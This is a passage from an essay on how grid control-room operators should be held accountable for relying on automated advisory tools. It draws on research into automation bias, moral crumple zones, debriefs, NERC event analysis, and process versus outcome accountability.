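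Another objection is that written justifications take time. If a tool makes 20 recommendations in a shift and each justification takes three minutes, operators spend an hour writing. On a busy day, that hour may come from the telephone calls and security studies that would have shown whether the advice was sound. The burden is greatest when the network is stressed, because the tool then makes more recommendations and operators have less time for each.

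This objection is stronger against some kinds of accountability than others. Accountable players in Wilkins's hospital game did not find it significantly more demanding than other players did, but they didn't have to write out their reasons while patients waited. A colleague's question the next day about one decision takes almost no time away from making it, whereas requiring a written reason for every recommendation takes time from every decision, including the many that need no discussion.

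### Who absorbs the blame

Operators may also doubt that the people asking for explanations want to know how they reached their decision. Elish (2019) gives them grounds for suspicion in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who had limited control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails, protecting the machine's reputation.

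One of her main examples is the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room operators believed there was too much water and shut off the pumps that were supplying more. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

Their decision made the accident worse, as Elish acknowledges, but it was reasonable given what they could see. No instrument directly showed the level of the cooling water that mattered, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. News reports nevertheless concentrated on human error, meaning the operators' error. The presidential commission on the accident described systemic problems at the plant,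 but also wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor.

The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, shows how automation can mislead people who do attend to it. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. At times the angle was so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot who judged each action by the alarm that followed would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

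US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of an aircraft, and courts have upheld this even though software now controls most of a flight. Elish complains that automation has spread control among designers, managers and operators while "responsibility has not scaled accordingly".

FirstEnergy's operators were in a similar position when NERC called them "complicit". They deserved some of the blame because they had dismissed good evidence from other people. But if the company had demanded explanations only from the operators, it would have learned little about why the computer staff had not told them that servers were failing.

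A justification requirement could set operators up in advance as a crumple zone, absorbing blame for failures that others helped cause. An operator might accept a GridOptions plan, write that it keeps every line within limits, and sign the entry. If the forecast behind the plan then proves badly wrong and a line overloads, the record will contain the operator's name and a reason that now looks naive, but nothing from the person who supplied the forecast or the managers who decided to use a tool that did not display its own uncertainty. An investigator who starts from that record will therefore examine the operator's decision first.

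Elish still considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society as people can. Not every automated system has a moral crumple zone. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians rapidly entered an incorrect series of commands. The machine displayed an error indicating that it had not delivered the dose, so the technicians delivered it again. Press reports blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became widely known, months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault. In Elish's account, the nearest person is more likely to be blamed immediately after a highly publicised accident.

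Elish's evidence concerns how the press, officials and the public assign responsibility. The claim that the prospect of blame makes people check less needs a further argument, which is that accountability can encourage verification only if operators believe a careful check will count in their favour. If they expect to be blamed for any bad result, however carefully they worked, they lose that reason to check. This argument is plausible, but neither Elish's cases nor the pilot experiment tests it. It is also a much stronger objection to outcome accountability than to process accountability. An operator whose record shows a comparison with the latest forecast and a call to the substation has some protection, provided that reviewers judge the record by what the operator could have known at the time.

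### Imposed and internalised accountability

In their 2012 report, Mosier and colleagues drew a more moderate conclusion from the pilot experiment than outright opponents do. They thought emphasising accountability for decision processes could still help reduce automation bias, but that professionals' accountability needs to be "internalized rather than imposed". Accountability is imposed when somebody else announces that they will demand an explanation, and internalised when people regard explaining and defending their decisions as part of doing the job well, even if nobody has said they will ask.

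According to the report, this requires airline cultures that support accountability for how pilots decide, and enough training in how the automation works for pilots to know which indicators to check, what information is relevant and where to find it.

The second condition matters because willingness alone does not make a check useful. A conscientious grid operator might compare a GridOptions plan with the tool's own full recalculation, see that the two agree, and feel they have met their duty to verify, even though both rest on the same forecast. An operator who knew how the tool works would look at a newer forecast instead. Operators who are pressed to check without this knowledge may do more checks of the wrong kind.

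Another of Skitka's studies supports the emphasis on finding the right information. She asked 70 students to imagine that they were flying a twin-engine aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that the first engine was normal and the second was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which differed in how reliable the computer and the gauges were and how far the nearest airport was.

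On average, the students favoured neither the computer nor the gauges. When either was more reliable, the great majority followed it. The distance to the airport, and so the danger of a mistake, made no difference. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had probably followed wrong directives because they acted before looking at the other instruments, not because they looked and still believed the computer.

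If she is right, showing operators contradictory information may achieve much of what accountability is supposed to achieve, without requiring anyone to explain anything. But the comparison makes this solution look better than it is, because the students had no other work to do and the story stated exactly how reliable each source was. An operator has to find the contradictory forecast, notice that it matters and judge which forecast to trust. Operators still need a reason to look for it, and advocates of accountability argue that it provides one.

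The weak point in the case for internalised accountability is that it rests on pilots' own answers after they had flown, which leaves cause and effect uncertain. The experiment with pilots did not create this sense of accountability, so a company that wants its operators to feel accountable has little experimental guidance on how to achieve that.

Imposed accountability may also become internalised. Most professionals acquired their standards partly from teachers and senior colleagues who asked them to explain what they were doing. Operators may later ask themselves the same questions that felt like an imposition in the first month. An announcement before a single simulator session could not show whether this happens, because the pilots had no time to adopt the questions as their own.

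## The case for shared review after events

Operators could learn to question a tool by regularly reviewing past decisions with colleagues. Advocates of shared review think this would do more than demanding explanations to help operators trust a tool as much as it deserves. In their view, operators check poorly mainly because they don't know where a tool tends to fail, and one operator sees too few failures to find out. A group that pools its cases can learn faster. But people will describe their own mistakes only if they trust the company not to punish honest errors.

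### Reviewing one decision

Suppose an operator adopts a GridOptions plan at eight in the evening. The next afternoon the wind is stronger than expected, a line exceeds its limit, and a colleague has to pay a power station to reduce its output. A week later, both operators spend 20 minutes reviewing the case with a forecaster and an engineer who maintains the tool.

The group begins with what the tool showed. The engineer brings up the table as it stood at eight o'clock, when the plan kept every line within limits. They then ask what else was visible. The forecaster recalls issuing a new wind forecast at half past seven, which the operator could have opened in another window. The group has to separate what was on the screen, what the operator could have found by looking, and what nobody knew yet.

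Next they ask what the operator checked. The operator had looked only at the tool's full recalculation, which used the same older forecast as the table. When they ask about the decision, the operator says that several plans looked equally safe and this one needed the least switching.

Finally, they agree on what to change. The engineer will display the forecast's age beside the table, and the forecaster will telephone when a new forecast differs sharply from the previous one. The only new check for operators will be to open the newest forecast on windy evenings.

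A review after an event needs to include both the people who maintain a tool and the people who use it. At FirstEnergy, a review limited to the operators would have missed what the computer staff knew.

### What the studies of debriefs found

Researchers call such meetings "debriefs" or "after-action reviews" and have studied them mostly in military and medical training. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 31 studies with 46 separate samples and 2,136 participants or teams. They counted a meeting as a debrief only if participants worked out lessons for themselves, discussed specific events, used more than one source of information, and met to improve rather than to judge anyone.

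Debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average, or 0.54 excluding three studies with unusually large effects. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli express the first figure as a 25% improvement because the average person after debriefing would do better than about 75% of people without it, compared with 50% if debriefs had no effect. This change in rank doesn't mean that people made a quarter fewer errors.

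That is a large gain for meetings that averaged 18 minutes. In a later meta-analysis, Keiser and Arthur found a larger effect of 0.79, according to Muñoz (2022).

Limits in the research make the gain less certain for a control room. Forty of the 46 samples in the earlier meta-analysis came from simulated tasks, although the six from real settings still showed an effect of 0.56. Many studies did not assign people to debriefs at random. Effects were larger when someone rated performance (1.07) than when researchers measured it objectively (0.58), so raters may have been generous to people they knew had taken part. The analysis covered performance in general, so it does not show whether debriefs make people verify automated advice.

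The evidence is of limited use to companies designing a review. Debriefs with an impartial facilitator had three times the effect of those without one, but only two samples lacked a facilitator. Video and other recordings made almost no difference. Debriefs aimed at a whole team seemed to work best when researchers also measured the team's performance, but the effect fell from 1.20 to 0.55 without the outlying studies.

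The evidence that debriefs work is stronger than the evidence that participants must be safe from punishment. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli excluded meetings held mainly to judge people, so they had no punitive reviews for comparison. Their case for protection comes from research on performance appraisals. People who think a rating could lead to punishment become more defensive and share less information, and raters become less accurate when a personnel decision depends on the result. This makes it plausible that operators would hold back in a disciplinary meeting, but it does not show how much worse their later decisions would be.

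### Why reviewers need to look at successes

Most careless decisions to follow a good tool turn out well. Suppose a tool gives a sound plan on 95 evenings out of 100, and an operator adopts every plan without checking it. The operator is equally careless every evening, but at most five plans can cause trouble. Some of those will do no harm, because the wind drops or a colleague notices in time. A company that reviews only what went wrong will see a few bad evenings and may mistake them for lapses by someone who normally checks.

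Reviewing only the cases in which GridOptions gave bad advice would also make it seem less reliable than it is, and operators may start to override good advice. To judge when to rely on it, they need to know the conditions in which it is usually right as well as those in which it fails.

Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, tested whether soldiers benefit from reviewing their successes as well as their failures in a series of navigation exercises. After each day's training, some soldiers reviewed only their failures, while others reviewed both. Those who reviewed both improved more. Navigation differs from choosing a switching plan because soldiers soon find out whether they have reached the right place, while an operator who overrides a plan never sees how it would have performed.

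A grid company could supply some of the missing feedback. By the next day it has measurements of the actual flows, so engineers could recalculate the plans the operator rejected. If the company reviewed a few ordinary evenings each month, chosen at random, it could find unchecked advice that happened to be right and overrides that made matters worse. The reviews would also give operators credit for good checks. *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the US health research agency AHRQ, advises leaders to reinforce what went well and avoid blaming individuals for what did not.

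### How the North American grid reviews events

The North American grid has its own system of shared review, which NERC runs with six regional bodies. The reviews are meant to establish what happened in an event, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. Companies take part voluntarily, but a NERC standard called EOP-004 separately requires them to report certain events. NERC and the US Department of Energy require these reports within 24 hours or by the end of the next business day, according to *Event Analysis & Reporting* by ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies.

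NERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Event Analysis Process* (2019) is version 4.0 of the voluntary process and took effect in January 2020. NERC has since produced version 5.0, which ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) links to. *Reliability 201* (Penney, 2024), a training course for the Texas region, also sets out the process's six steps. The company proposes a category for the event, discusses the analysis with its regional body, submits a brief report and, if necessary, a longer one, and helps draft any lessons for the industry. NERC and the regional body then close the case.

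The categories run from 1 to 5 according to the effect on the grid. Under version 4.0, an unexpected outage of three or more major pieces of equipment caused by a common disturbance fell into Category 1. An unintended loss of 300 megawatts of customer demand for more than 15 minutes fell into Category 2, and a loss of 10,000 megawatts or more into Category 5.

Category 1 also covers some software failures. In version 4.0, an event qualified if a control centre lost enough monitoring or control to significantly affect operating decisions for 30 minutes. Under Penney's 2024 wording, a loss qualifies if it "degrades" real-time decisions for that long, and a complete loss falls under Category 2. FirstEnergy's alarm failure would probably have qualified under either version, even if no line had failed that afternoon.

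The mandatory rule is narrower, since NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations 2018 2020* explains that from April 2019 EOP-004 had required a report only for a complete loss of monitoring or control lasting 30 minutes. FirstEnergy's system was still collecting valid measurements when its alarms stopped, so the alarm failure alone would probably not have met that threshold. NERC was concerned that the clearer standard might change how companies saw the need to report partial failures. These failures are especially relevant to omission errors, because operators whose screens still work may not realise that anything is missing.

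WECC, the regional body for western North America, asks companies for a draft brief report within 10 days of a Category 1 or 2 event and a final version within 20. Events in Category 3 and above need a fuller report covering the sequence of events, the causes and the corrective actions. At least three experts then study each event separately and propose codes for its causes before they meet to discuss them, which makes it harder for one confident colleague to decide the codes for everyone.

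The codes fall under seven headings: design, equipment, human performance, management, communication, training and other problems. None is specifically about reliance on software. Experts could classify an operator's acceptance of bad advice under human performance, training or design, so automation bias could be hard to find in the statistics.

Penney gives an example of how far the experts may look for causes. Lightning struck a line, and the line's protective equipment disconnected it correctly. Equipment on two other lines then disconnected them unnecessarily. On one, an engineer who had since retired had chosen an oversensitive setting in 2002, and nobody could establish why. On the other, the wiring design contained an error that a second person had missed when reviewing it, as had tests before the equipment entered service.

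No control-room operator caused any of this. A review conducted the same way would partly answer Elish's concern about moral crumple zones, since it would trace an operator's mistake back to the people who built the tool or supplied its forecast.

NERC publishes the resulting lessons without naming the company. NERC's *Event Analysis* page offers every lesson since 2010, and NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced a new one on a control system that had switched over to its backup. Other companies can therefore learn from failures they have not had. But version 4.0 told companies to leave out details of particular vendors' products unless they had coordinated with the vendor. If a commercial tool gave poor advice, its other users might read the lesson without learning that it was about their tool.

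### Near misses

The event categories leave out most of what operators would need to discuss to rely on an advisory tool properly. No equipment or customers are lost when an operator adopts a bad plan but a drop in the wind prevents the harm, or when an operator notices the fault and rejects the plan. Serious events are also too rare to provide regular practice in review. WECC typically records fewer than one event a year in Category 2 or above across its region. NERC did ask companies to document positive outcomes, but only when analysing an event that had already gone wrong.

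A near miss is an occurrence that could have caused harm but did not. NERC encourages companies to share lessons from any occurrence on the grid, even one that does not call for an event analysis, and version 4.0 assigned Category 0 to significant events that fit no other numbered category. WECC normally logs and closes a Category 0 event, but it can ask for a full report on an event in any category. Penney lists unusual Category 0 events among those that NERC and the federal energy regulator investigate together.

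NERC's system also depends on companies to volunteer cases, and a company can't volunteer a case it hasn't heard about. Operators may be the only people who know that they almost adopted a bad plan. A company that wants to learn from these cases needs an easy way for operators to report them, such as a short end-of-shift note on what the tool recommended and what made the operator doubt it. These notes would be especially useful for deciding how much to rely on the tool because they record which outside information exposed its mistakes.

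Operators have little reason to write such notes if nobody responds. They have even less if a manager reads one as an admission that the operator nearly caused an overload.

### Keeping review apart from enforcement

NERC and its regional bodies also enforce reliability standards, so a company that describes its failures frankly gives information to an organisation that can penalise it. WECC deals with this by withholding the experts' report on causes from its enforcement staff. The report also carries a notice forbidding its use to monitor compliance or enforce standards.

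The company's own brief report has no such protection. WECC's audit team reads it for possible breaches of the standards and, if necessary, takes them up with the company. Under version 4.0, participating American companies also accepted that government authorities could obtain their reports on request. A company therefore has reason to write its brief report with a lawyer's advice, and the experts who assign causes have to work from what the company was willing to tell them.

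The separation also protects the company more than the operator. WECC can promise not to use the report on causes in an enforcement case, but the operator's employer decides whether to discipline the operator, so in practice a just culture depends on how the employer makes that decision.

Three operators might each adopt the same bad plan. One opens the newest forecast but misreads it. Another skips the forecast, as everyone on that shift usually does. The third never opens it but writes in the log that they did. Under a just culture, the company would not punish the misreading, but it would treat the false entry as misconduct. The skipped forecast is harder to judge. Punishing one person for a habit the whole shift shares would teach the others to hide it, while ignoring the habit would suggest that the check doesn't matter. The company could instead find out why the shift stopped checking,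 agree on a routine that operators can follow on a busy evening, and hold them to it from then on.

Whoever leads the review should not also decide on discipline. If the same manager does both, operators have to guess whether an honest answer will count against them later. The separation cannot be absolute, because a review may uncover something like the false log entry. The company should therefore say in advance what would lead to a disciplinary case.

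### Hindsight

Reviewers know how the event ended, which can make the warning signs look more obvious than they were. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, asked people to read about past events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and to judge how likely various outcomes had been. Being told that a particular outcome had occurred made people judge it more likely, whether or not it was the true one. It also changed which facts in the account they judged relevant. They were largely unaware of the effect, and they overestimated how much others had known without being told the outcome.

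A reviewer who knows that the wind rose will therefore see the newer forecast as the crucial evidence. At eight in the evening, it may have been one of several forecasts, most of which had changed little that month. The review could recommend that operators pay attention to a signal they could have recognised only afterwards, which would give them one more thing to check without making them better at telling which checks matter.

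This criticism applies more to some judgements of FirstEnergy's operators than to others. The long silence of the alarms looks ominous to anyone who knows about the blackout, but an operator on an ordinary afternoon might have taken it to mean only that nothing was wrong. AEP's second call is different because an operator could see at the time that it contradicted the silent alarms.

Withholding the outcome can reduce the problem. A facilitator could show colleagues who were not on shift the screens and messages from eight o'clock, ask what they would check and which plan they would choose, and only then reveal what happened. If most of them also accept the bad plan, the company has learned that the display misleads competent people. Including successes also helps, because reviewers can no longer assume that every case ended badly.

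Having WECC's experts make separate proposals does not solve this problem, because they all already know that an event occurred. A facilitator also cannot hide the outcome from the operator who made the decision, and that operator's memory may have changed to fit it. Mosier's pilots, for example, "remembered" cues that had never appeared. Recordings of screens and telephone calls are therefore useful evidence, even though video did not make debriefs more effective on average. The operator log may also help establish the order of events.

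### Whether protection removes the pressure to check

Supporters of stricter accountability worry that operators will become careless if their company promises not to penalize honest errors, because they might no longer have a reason to check.

But students in the flight task checked more when they merely expected to answer for their performance, and operators can expect probing questions from colleagues without expecting a penalty. Such a review is itself a form of process accountability. People may care a good deal about looking competent to the colleagues they work with every day.

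Some of the benefit of debriefs may come from this expectation. The studies that Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined used an average of about three sessions, so after the first one, participants often knew they would soon have to discuss their next performance. They may have improved because of what they learned in the discussion, because they prepared for the next one, or both. Comparing people who had debriefs with people who didn't cannot separate these explanations.

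For the same reason, operators can lose the pressure to check automated advice even if their company has promised nothing about blame. If the company reviews only serious events, most operators can expect never to be asked about their reliance on a tool. Selecting decisions at random would give each one some chance of review, and a colleague from another shift might ask harder questions than close workmates who want to spare each other embarrassment. Reviewers would also have to avoid treating checks that found nothing as a waste of time, or operators would learn to check less.

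## What operators should answer for, when and to whom

Advocates of accountability, its opponents and supporters of shared review disagree partly because they imagine different kinds of questioning. An advocate may imagine a colleague asking how an operator chose tomorrow's switching plan. An opponent may imagine a manager demanding to know why the operator accepted a bad plan after a line has overloaded. These two forms of accountability could have opposite effects on how operators check automated advice.

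Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse. They concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under particular conditions. Four of these matter most in a control room. People must know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves. The questions must be about how they decided rather than how things turned out. People must not know which answer the questioner would prefer, and they must accept that the questioner has a legitimate reason to ask.

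### Explaining a decision already made

In the political-opinion experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, all the accountable participants knew from the start that they would have to explain their opinions, but some wrote down their thoughts only after marking those opinions on a scale.

Among people who wrote before marking their opinions, those expecting to talk to a listener with unknown views averaged 2.05 for complexity, compared with 1.56 for those expecting no discussion. Among people who marked their opinions first, the averages were 1.39 and 1.64 respectively. Expecting the conversation raised complexity by about half a point when people wrote before taking a position and lowered it by a quarter of a point when they wrote afterwards. These differences are modest on a scale from 1 to 7, and even the highest group average was below the score for mentioning two separate considerations.

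Taking a position did not simplify people's thinking if their answers were confidential. They became defensive only when they had both taken a position and expected to explain it. Tetlock and colleagues also cite a business simulation by Fox and Staw, in which people put the most extra money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. Facing a tough questioner can therefore make people less willing to abandon a bad decision.

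FirstEnergy's operators did not follow up on AEP's first call, and a second came 47 minutes later. If a supervisor had demanded between the calls that they justify not following up, they might have been even readier to dismiss the second. If the supervisor had instead asked what evidence would change their minds, they would have had less to defend.

Operators using GridOptions have an advantage here because they see the plans the evening before and can reconsider until they give the first switching order. A company could tell them to treat the chosen plan as provisional until then.

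### Knowing what the questioner wants to hear

In the political-opinion experiment, knowing the listener's politics shifted people's opinions by up to about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale, where higher scores were more liberal. People who expected no discussion averaged 4.80, those who expected a liberal listener averaged 5.48, and those who expected a conservative one averaged 4.36.

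People shifted toward the listener's view only if they had written down their thoughts before giving an opinion, so they seem to have reached agreement by imagining how the listener saw the issue, rather than out of lazy, unthinking habit as Tetlock and colleagues had thought. An operator could likewise examine a plan at length and in good faith, and still arrive at the answer the boss wanted.

Some of these shifts do not last. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience and snap back once it has gone. An operator might check every recommendation while a particular supervisor is on duty and stop when the supervisor goes home.

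Experienced professionals also favour what their audience will accept. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. The paper reports that accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasise what the people they answered to would accept.

This condition is the hardest for a grid company to meet. Wilkins points out that at work people usually know who will judge them. Operators have a reason to follow GridOptions' advice if the manager who introduced it will be asking the questions, and a reason to override it if the questioner is a veteran who distrusts software. Either way, accountability would change how often they follow the tool without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

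A company can weaken the effect by choosing a questioner with no known preference, such as an operator from another shift, or by adding a second questioner whose preference is opposite to the first's. In *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga says that managers tend to rate staff generously when they must face them. Sluga suggests making these managers also answer to another audience, such as a committee that compares ratings. Similarly, an operator could discuss a plan with both the engineer who maintains the tool and a colleague who would have to deal with an overload.

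People may choose whatever is easiest to defend, even when they can't guess what their questioner prefers. The National Academies list an indiscriminate aversion to ambiguity among the harmful effects of accountability, which leads people to avoid options whose odds they don't know, even good ones. A grid operator could more easily defend paying a power station to reduce its output than trying an unfamiliar arrangement of substations. If the arrangement would have worked, customers pay for a reduction that wasn't needed.

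### Whether the questioner has a right to ask

The wording of a question can suggest why someone is asking it. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, contrast asking people to explain how they reached a conclusion with telling them that they "will be required to" do so, and "justify/defend your views" with "help us to understand why you see things as you do". Being told to explain or defend themselves may make people feel like suspects, whereas the friendlier wordings suggest that they have something to contribute.

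Researchers have not established how much these differences affect decisions, but Patil and colleagues cite a large body of work showing that people react badly to control systems that portray them as lazy or incompetent. Some airline pilots may have heard the announcement as a sign of distrust. That could also explain why it had no significant effect, but nobody tested a friendlier version.

If a company requires an explanation only when operators override a tool, operators may reasonably conclude that the company trusts the software more than them. Also asking them to explain why they accepted some recommendations would avoid that impression. Operators are also more likely to accept questions from someone who knows the work and can explain what the answers are for.

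### Process against outcome in the laboratory

Most experiments that compare process and outcome accountability favour process accountability. Sluga reports that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found people judged probabilities more accurately when they expected to answer for how they reached their judgements rather than for the results. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people who answered for their decision process committed fewer further resources to a failing course of action than those who answered for the outcome. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues later tried to reproduce Simonson and Staw's result and failed.

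Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested two reasons for the difference. People cannot fully control an outcome, so answering for it may cause stress that harms their judgement. Outcome accountability also gives people no guidance, and they compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player. Sluga doubts both explanations. The only study Sluga knew of that had measured stress found similar levels under both kinds of accountability. Telling people that someone will ask about their reasoning also gives them little more guidance than telling them to be accurate.

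Patil and colleagues suggest that attention may also explain some of the apparent advantage of process accountability. Experimenters usually promised the process group an interview, but in several studies, including the one by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, they offered the outcome group only a bonus for good results. The interview may have made people feel that their views mattered, whatever the questions were about.

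Studies conflict on whether process accountability makes people look at more information, which is what a grid company would most like to know. Dalla Via and colleagues tracked people's eye movements during a simulated investment decision and found that people searched more under process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates used a related method and found no difference in how much information people gathered. Their participants apparently made better use of the information they had, but that would not help an operator who never opened the newest forecast.

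Process accountability can also introduce errors. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment by Slaughter, Bagger and Li in which people who had to justify their procedures showed the decoy effect. A decoy is an inferior option that makes a similar, slightly better one look attractive. A table of 20 or 30 switching plans could easily contain one. If plan A beats plan B in every column, an operator can cite that comparison to justify choosing A, even though plan C, which is harder to compare with either, might be safer.

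Another difficulty is that the experiments mostly left people to guess what a good process was, whereas companies write procedures. Once operators know the approved steps, they can satisfy a reviewer by following them. Suppose a procedure written for winter tells operators to check the demand forecast. On a summer afternoon, the larger risk may be that clouds cut solar output, and an operator who follows the procedure exactly will miss it. Sluga notes that people perform better under outcome accountability when the prescribed standard is wrong for the task.

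*Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) describes two errors people can make when conditions change, sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. A reviewer can discover either error by asking why the operator chose those checks, but one who asks only whether the operator completed the checklist will miss cases of sticking too closely to the rules.

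### A tournament in which outcome accountability won

Laboratory studies favored process accountability, but that result did not hold in a much longer experiment. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* describes a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 participants. They gave probabilities on up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and could revise them until each question closed. Nearly all had 90 minutes of training in practices that had previously improved forecasts, such as checking how often similar events had happened.

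The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to answer for outcomes, process or both equally. Those accountable for process received a monthly score out of 100. Half the score depended on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, including how often they updated a forecast and how many news links they opened. The other half depended on how useful other forecasters found their written reasons.

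Those accountable for outcomes received a Brier score, which measures the gap between a forecast and what happened. Each possible answer counts as 1 if it proves true and 0 if it does not. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the forecaster's probabilities, so it ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives an event a 75% chance of happening and a 25% chance of not happening scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 if it happens.

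When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the combined group 0.297 and the process group 0.330, where lower scores are better. The outcome group's lead grew with time. Its individual forecasters were about as accurate as those in the process group on early questions, but more accurate on later ones.

In all three groups, people who reported using the prescribed practices more were more accurate. The researchers think people who answered for results did better because they were freer to experiment and to adapt as events changed. They also think process accountability may work better where standard practice leads more reliably to good results, but they did not test this by comparing predictable tasks with unpredictable ones. The process group also lost more of its members during the tournament, and its scores partly rewarded activity, such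 as opening links, that does not necessarily improve a forecast.

Process accountability did make people better at explaining themselves. Readers revised their own forecasts 10.6% of the times they saw a comment from the process group, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. When they did, their accuracy improved by about the same amount whichever group the comment came from. This is somewhat encouraging for shared review, which depends on operators explaining their reasoning in a way that colleagues can use.

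A grid operator's work lies between the laboratory tasks and the tournament. Line loadings follow from known physics once the flows are known, but the wind can change from what was forecast. Outcome accountability would be harder to apply to operators than to the forecasters, who received a clear score about three times a month, because most of an operator's evenings end without an overload no matter how the operator chose the plan.

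Suppose a careful operator has an overload on 2% of evenings and a careless one on 5%. Over 50 evenings, the careless operator has about a 30% chance of having no more overloads than the careful one. A company that compared the two on results alone would often reward the wrong person or see no difference. It could learn more from the combined results of all its operators over several years, while asking individuals how they made their decisions. Forecasters held accountable for both process and outcomes were individually about as accurate as those held accountable only for outcomes, so a company can use both kinds of accountability.

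### When a justified check finds nothing

Operators won't believe they answer for their decision process unless their supervisors judge them that way. People find it hard to judge others by process even when they agree with the principle. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* reports experiments in which participants knew everything the decision maker had known, yet rated the thinking as better when the result was good, even though those who were asked said the outcome should not count.

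The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors’ Evaluations Overweight Subordinates’ Performance Outcomes?*, compared coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses, when luck may have decided the result. Coaches sharply lowered their ratings after narrow losses, and players became three times as likely to leave.

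The most relevant evidence for grid operators comes from auditors, who examine a company's accounts for errors and fraud. Auditors also spend much of their time checking figures that prove to be right. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer report in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* that about a quarter of the 112 auditors they studied had never found a serious misstatement. Auditing standards still require them to investigate warning signs, and each investigation takes time that the firm has budgeted for other work.

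In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) had supervisors evaluate auditors who had made the same justified extra checks. The supervisors gave lower ratings when the checks had found no misstatement. According to IFAC, the international accountants' federation, they did so even when the auditor had consulted them beforehand and they had approved the extra work.

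Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, found the same pattern. The penalty remained even when auditors recorded that the extra checks had put them over the time budget. A grid operator who writes "checked the new forecast, no change" might get no more credit than one who writes nothing.

Marshall, Mullis and colleagues dispute that this is a penalty. In two experiments with practising auditors, they separated the effects of making the check, finding a misstatement and exceeding the budget. Supervisors rewarded auditors who found a misstatement but did not mark down those who found nothing, even if they had gone over budget. The difference between a penalty and a missed reward may be small in practice in firms that rank staff against one another for raises and promotions, because an auditor who gets no credit for careful work can still fall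 behind a colleague who happened to find a misstatement.

Rewarding someone only once for a justified check that finds nothing can backfire. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer told all 112 auditors in their study that they had already made such a check. Half received a good evaluation for it and half a middling one. The auditors then reviewed another set of accounts in which sales had grown but measures such as the number of customers had fallen.

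Auditors who had received the good evaluation saw it as a stroke of luck unlikely to recur, which made them less inclined to investigate the new accounts. They recognised the more serious warning signs but did not act on them more readily. However, Shipman (2021) reports that in the published version of the research, auditors became more sceptical when rewards were consistent. One email congratulating an operator for checking a sound plan may therefore achieve little if everyone knows the annual appraisal will reward speed.

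Some supervisors reward careful work that finds nothing. NC State University's *How to Build a Team of ‘Appropriately Skeptical’ Financial Statement Auditors* describes a survey of 127 supervisors who evaluated a junior auditor in such a case. Supervisors tended to give better evaluations if they generally waited for evidence before making a judgement, had been rewarded for their own scepticism, or had worked where junior and senior staff consulted one another. These associations do not prove that a company could produce such supervisors by changing its culture, but they suggest that its senior managers also have to value checks that find nothing.

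Training evaluators to take the other person's point of view may also help. *A Matter of Perspective* reports an experiment in which this improved evaluations of auditors.

### Four minutes spent on good advice

Suppose an advisory tool recommends opening a coupler to relieve a line that will reach its limit in half an hour. The operator spends four minutes checking the latest wind forecast, comparing the live loading with the figure the tool used, and phoning the substation to make sure nobody is working on the equipment. The checks reveal no problems, so the operator opens the coupler and the line stays within its limit.

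A reviewer who judges by outcome sees that the line is safe and that accepting the advice immediately would have had the same result. If the reviewer also values speed, they would rate the operator slightly below a colleague who accepted similar advice in ten seconds. If the telephone call had revealed a maintenance crew at the coupler, the same reviewer would have praised the operator for spending four minutes checking.

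The operator learns that a check earns credit only when it finds a fault. Most checks find none, so the sensible response is to check less. An operator who wants recognition for being careful may instead look for reasons to override the advice, because an override shows that the check had an effect. Neither response would make the operator's reliance on the advice better calibrated.

A process reviewer asks what prompted the check, whether the information came from outside the tool, and whether there was time to check. The operator had half an hour, used three independent sources and would have changed the plan if any of them had disagreed. The reviewer therefore judges the decision good, and would have done so whatever answer had come from the substation. The operator learns that these sources were useful and that the tool was right under these conditions.

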